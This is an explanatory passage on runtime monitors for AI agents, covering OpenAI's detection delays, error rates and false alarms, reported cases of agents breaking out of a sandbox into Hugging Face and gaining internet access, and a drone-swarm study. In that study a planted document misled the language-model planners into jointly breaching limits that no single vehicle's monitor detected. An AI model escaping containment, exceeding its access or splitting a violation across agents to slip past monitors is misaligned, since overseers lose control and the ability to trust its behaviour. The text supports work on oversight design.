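With c at 2%, f at 6% and r at 3, the overhead is 20%. These values are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the actual ones. If engineers made the classifiers more sensitive and f doubled, the overhead would rise to 38%. Making this kind of monitor more sensitive increases computation as well as false alarms.

Each stage can also miss real cases. If the classifiers pass on 95% of them and the investigators recognise 90% of those they receive, the system detects about 86%.

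The delay is far longer than for a rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's first detection. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent that calls a tool every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that hour, whereas the evacuation monitor decides before a call takes effect.

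A monitor that takes an hour to raise an alert can still be fast enough. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitor, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had expanded the monitor in response to this incident, so passing the replay is weak evidence about other incidents, as it was for Cruise's updated collision software.

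A live case in September is more convincing. Business Today reports that within 15 minutes the monitor flagged a model that had gained internet access during training, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how often the monitor misses something, since missed events may go unnoticed.

OpenAI's rule treats doubt as a reason to pause, unlike the rule on the F-16, where doubt about the data counts against intervening. This makes sense because a needless pause in a training run mainly wastes time and money. Still, false alarms can add up. If a company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor raised a false alarm in one per 1,000, staff would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day, which would take 50 hours at 30 minutes each.

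### What verification can mean for each design

Engineers can verify a rule-based monitor much as they verify a geofence. They can prove that its code matches the rules, for example with CopilotVerifier, or compare it with another engine. They also have to show that every tool that could break a rule passes through the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that bypassed it, and added a test that checks every record-placing tool for this problem. The evidence that satisfies a rule must also be genuine, so an agent must not be able to issue its own launch authority. The trusted base therefore includes all the tools and the records of who approved what, both of which can change whenever the agent gets a new tool.

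A model-based monitor has no specification, so it cannot be proved correct. As with out-of-distribution detectors, the only way to verify it is to measure its error rates on representative cases. Real cases of misbehaviour are rare, and OpenAI's July evaluation used only a small set.

Error rates measured for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also go out of date, because the next model may reason differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evacuation rules still work when the model changes, because they apply to any call a model proposes.

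This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, which probably explains much of the difference. But a monitor that detects less misbehaviour would also raise fewer flags, so the count alone doesn't show how much better Astra behaves.

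### When every monitor reports compliance

A violation can be spread over several agents as well as over many steps. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. Each vehicle had its own monitor and a language model as its planner. Their orders prohibited compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval, but the group compiled one after a planted document misled the planners.

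Each vehicle had collected only one part of the profile, which its own rules allowed, so all four monitors reported no violation. A mission-level monitor that combined their reports found three violations: the vehicles had together collected the profile, the group had exceeded its limit on total radio transmissions, and one drone had entered a restricted zone without authorisation.

The transmission limit shows why better individual monitors would not help. In one version of the test, each vehicle was allowed to send up to 500 bytes and the group up to 900. Each vehicle sent only 300, but together they sent 1,200. No vehicle's monitor had information about what the others had sent. SOTER's theorem, which lets engineers combine modules that are safe by themselves, doesn't cover such a rule because the limit applies to the group rather than to any single module.

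A mission-level monitor depends on messages that can get lost. If one vehicle's report goes missing, the total appears to be 900 bytes, which is within the limit. The monitor therefore checks for gaps in the numbering of reports and for vehicles that have stopped reporting. When evidence is missing, it returns "unknown" instead of "no violation". The team tested four kinds of mission with all messages intact, with one lost, and with one vehicle silenced. A conventional central monitor wrongly cleared nine violations, while the new one cleared none.

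This caution has drawbacks. If the monitor treats a vehicle as silent after two seconds, it raises about three false warnings per mission. With a ten-second limit it raises none, but it takes about nine seconds to detect a vehicle that really has been cut off. Someone also has to decide what the group should do when the monitor reports "unknown", because if the group stops, a bad radio link can end the mission.

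The monitor needs little computing time. Evaluating the rules for 1,000 vehicles took 1.2 milliseconds, and with real messaging software it typically took 3.7 milliseconds to get from a report to a verdict. Kekatos and colleagues also ran one simplified group rule on MonPoly, which detected that at least three vehicles had collected data on the protected site within 30 seconds. But relying on the monitor now also means trusting the messaging system, a central clock and every vehicle to report honestly. The researchers describe their results as controlled experiments with known answers, not as a measure of how accurately the monitor would detect violations in the field.

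### OpenAI's case for monitoring as an additional layer

In its September overview of Astra, OpenAI calls alignment (making a model behave as intended) "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". It still monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, at a "significant compute cost" that it does not quantify.

OpenAI reverses the usual approach to runtime assurance by resting its safety claim mainly on the complex function and using the monitor to catch some of what goes wrong. This seems the right order because nobody outside the company knows how much the monitor misses. But OpenAI must then show that this learned function itself behaves safely.

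OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains broader access in deployment.

OpenAI also wants developers to justify these arrangements in writing. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous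 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover monitoring, alignment training and containment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend a live monitor with high recall, meaning it misses few real cases, and alerts that can summon staff and automatically pause a run. High recall usually brings more false alarms, some of which will pause healthy runs. A convincing safety case would have to include both error rates, how representative the test cases were, and how much harm an agent could do before the pause. The guidelines apply only to training, so they don't cover such evidence for monitors on agents that customers use.
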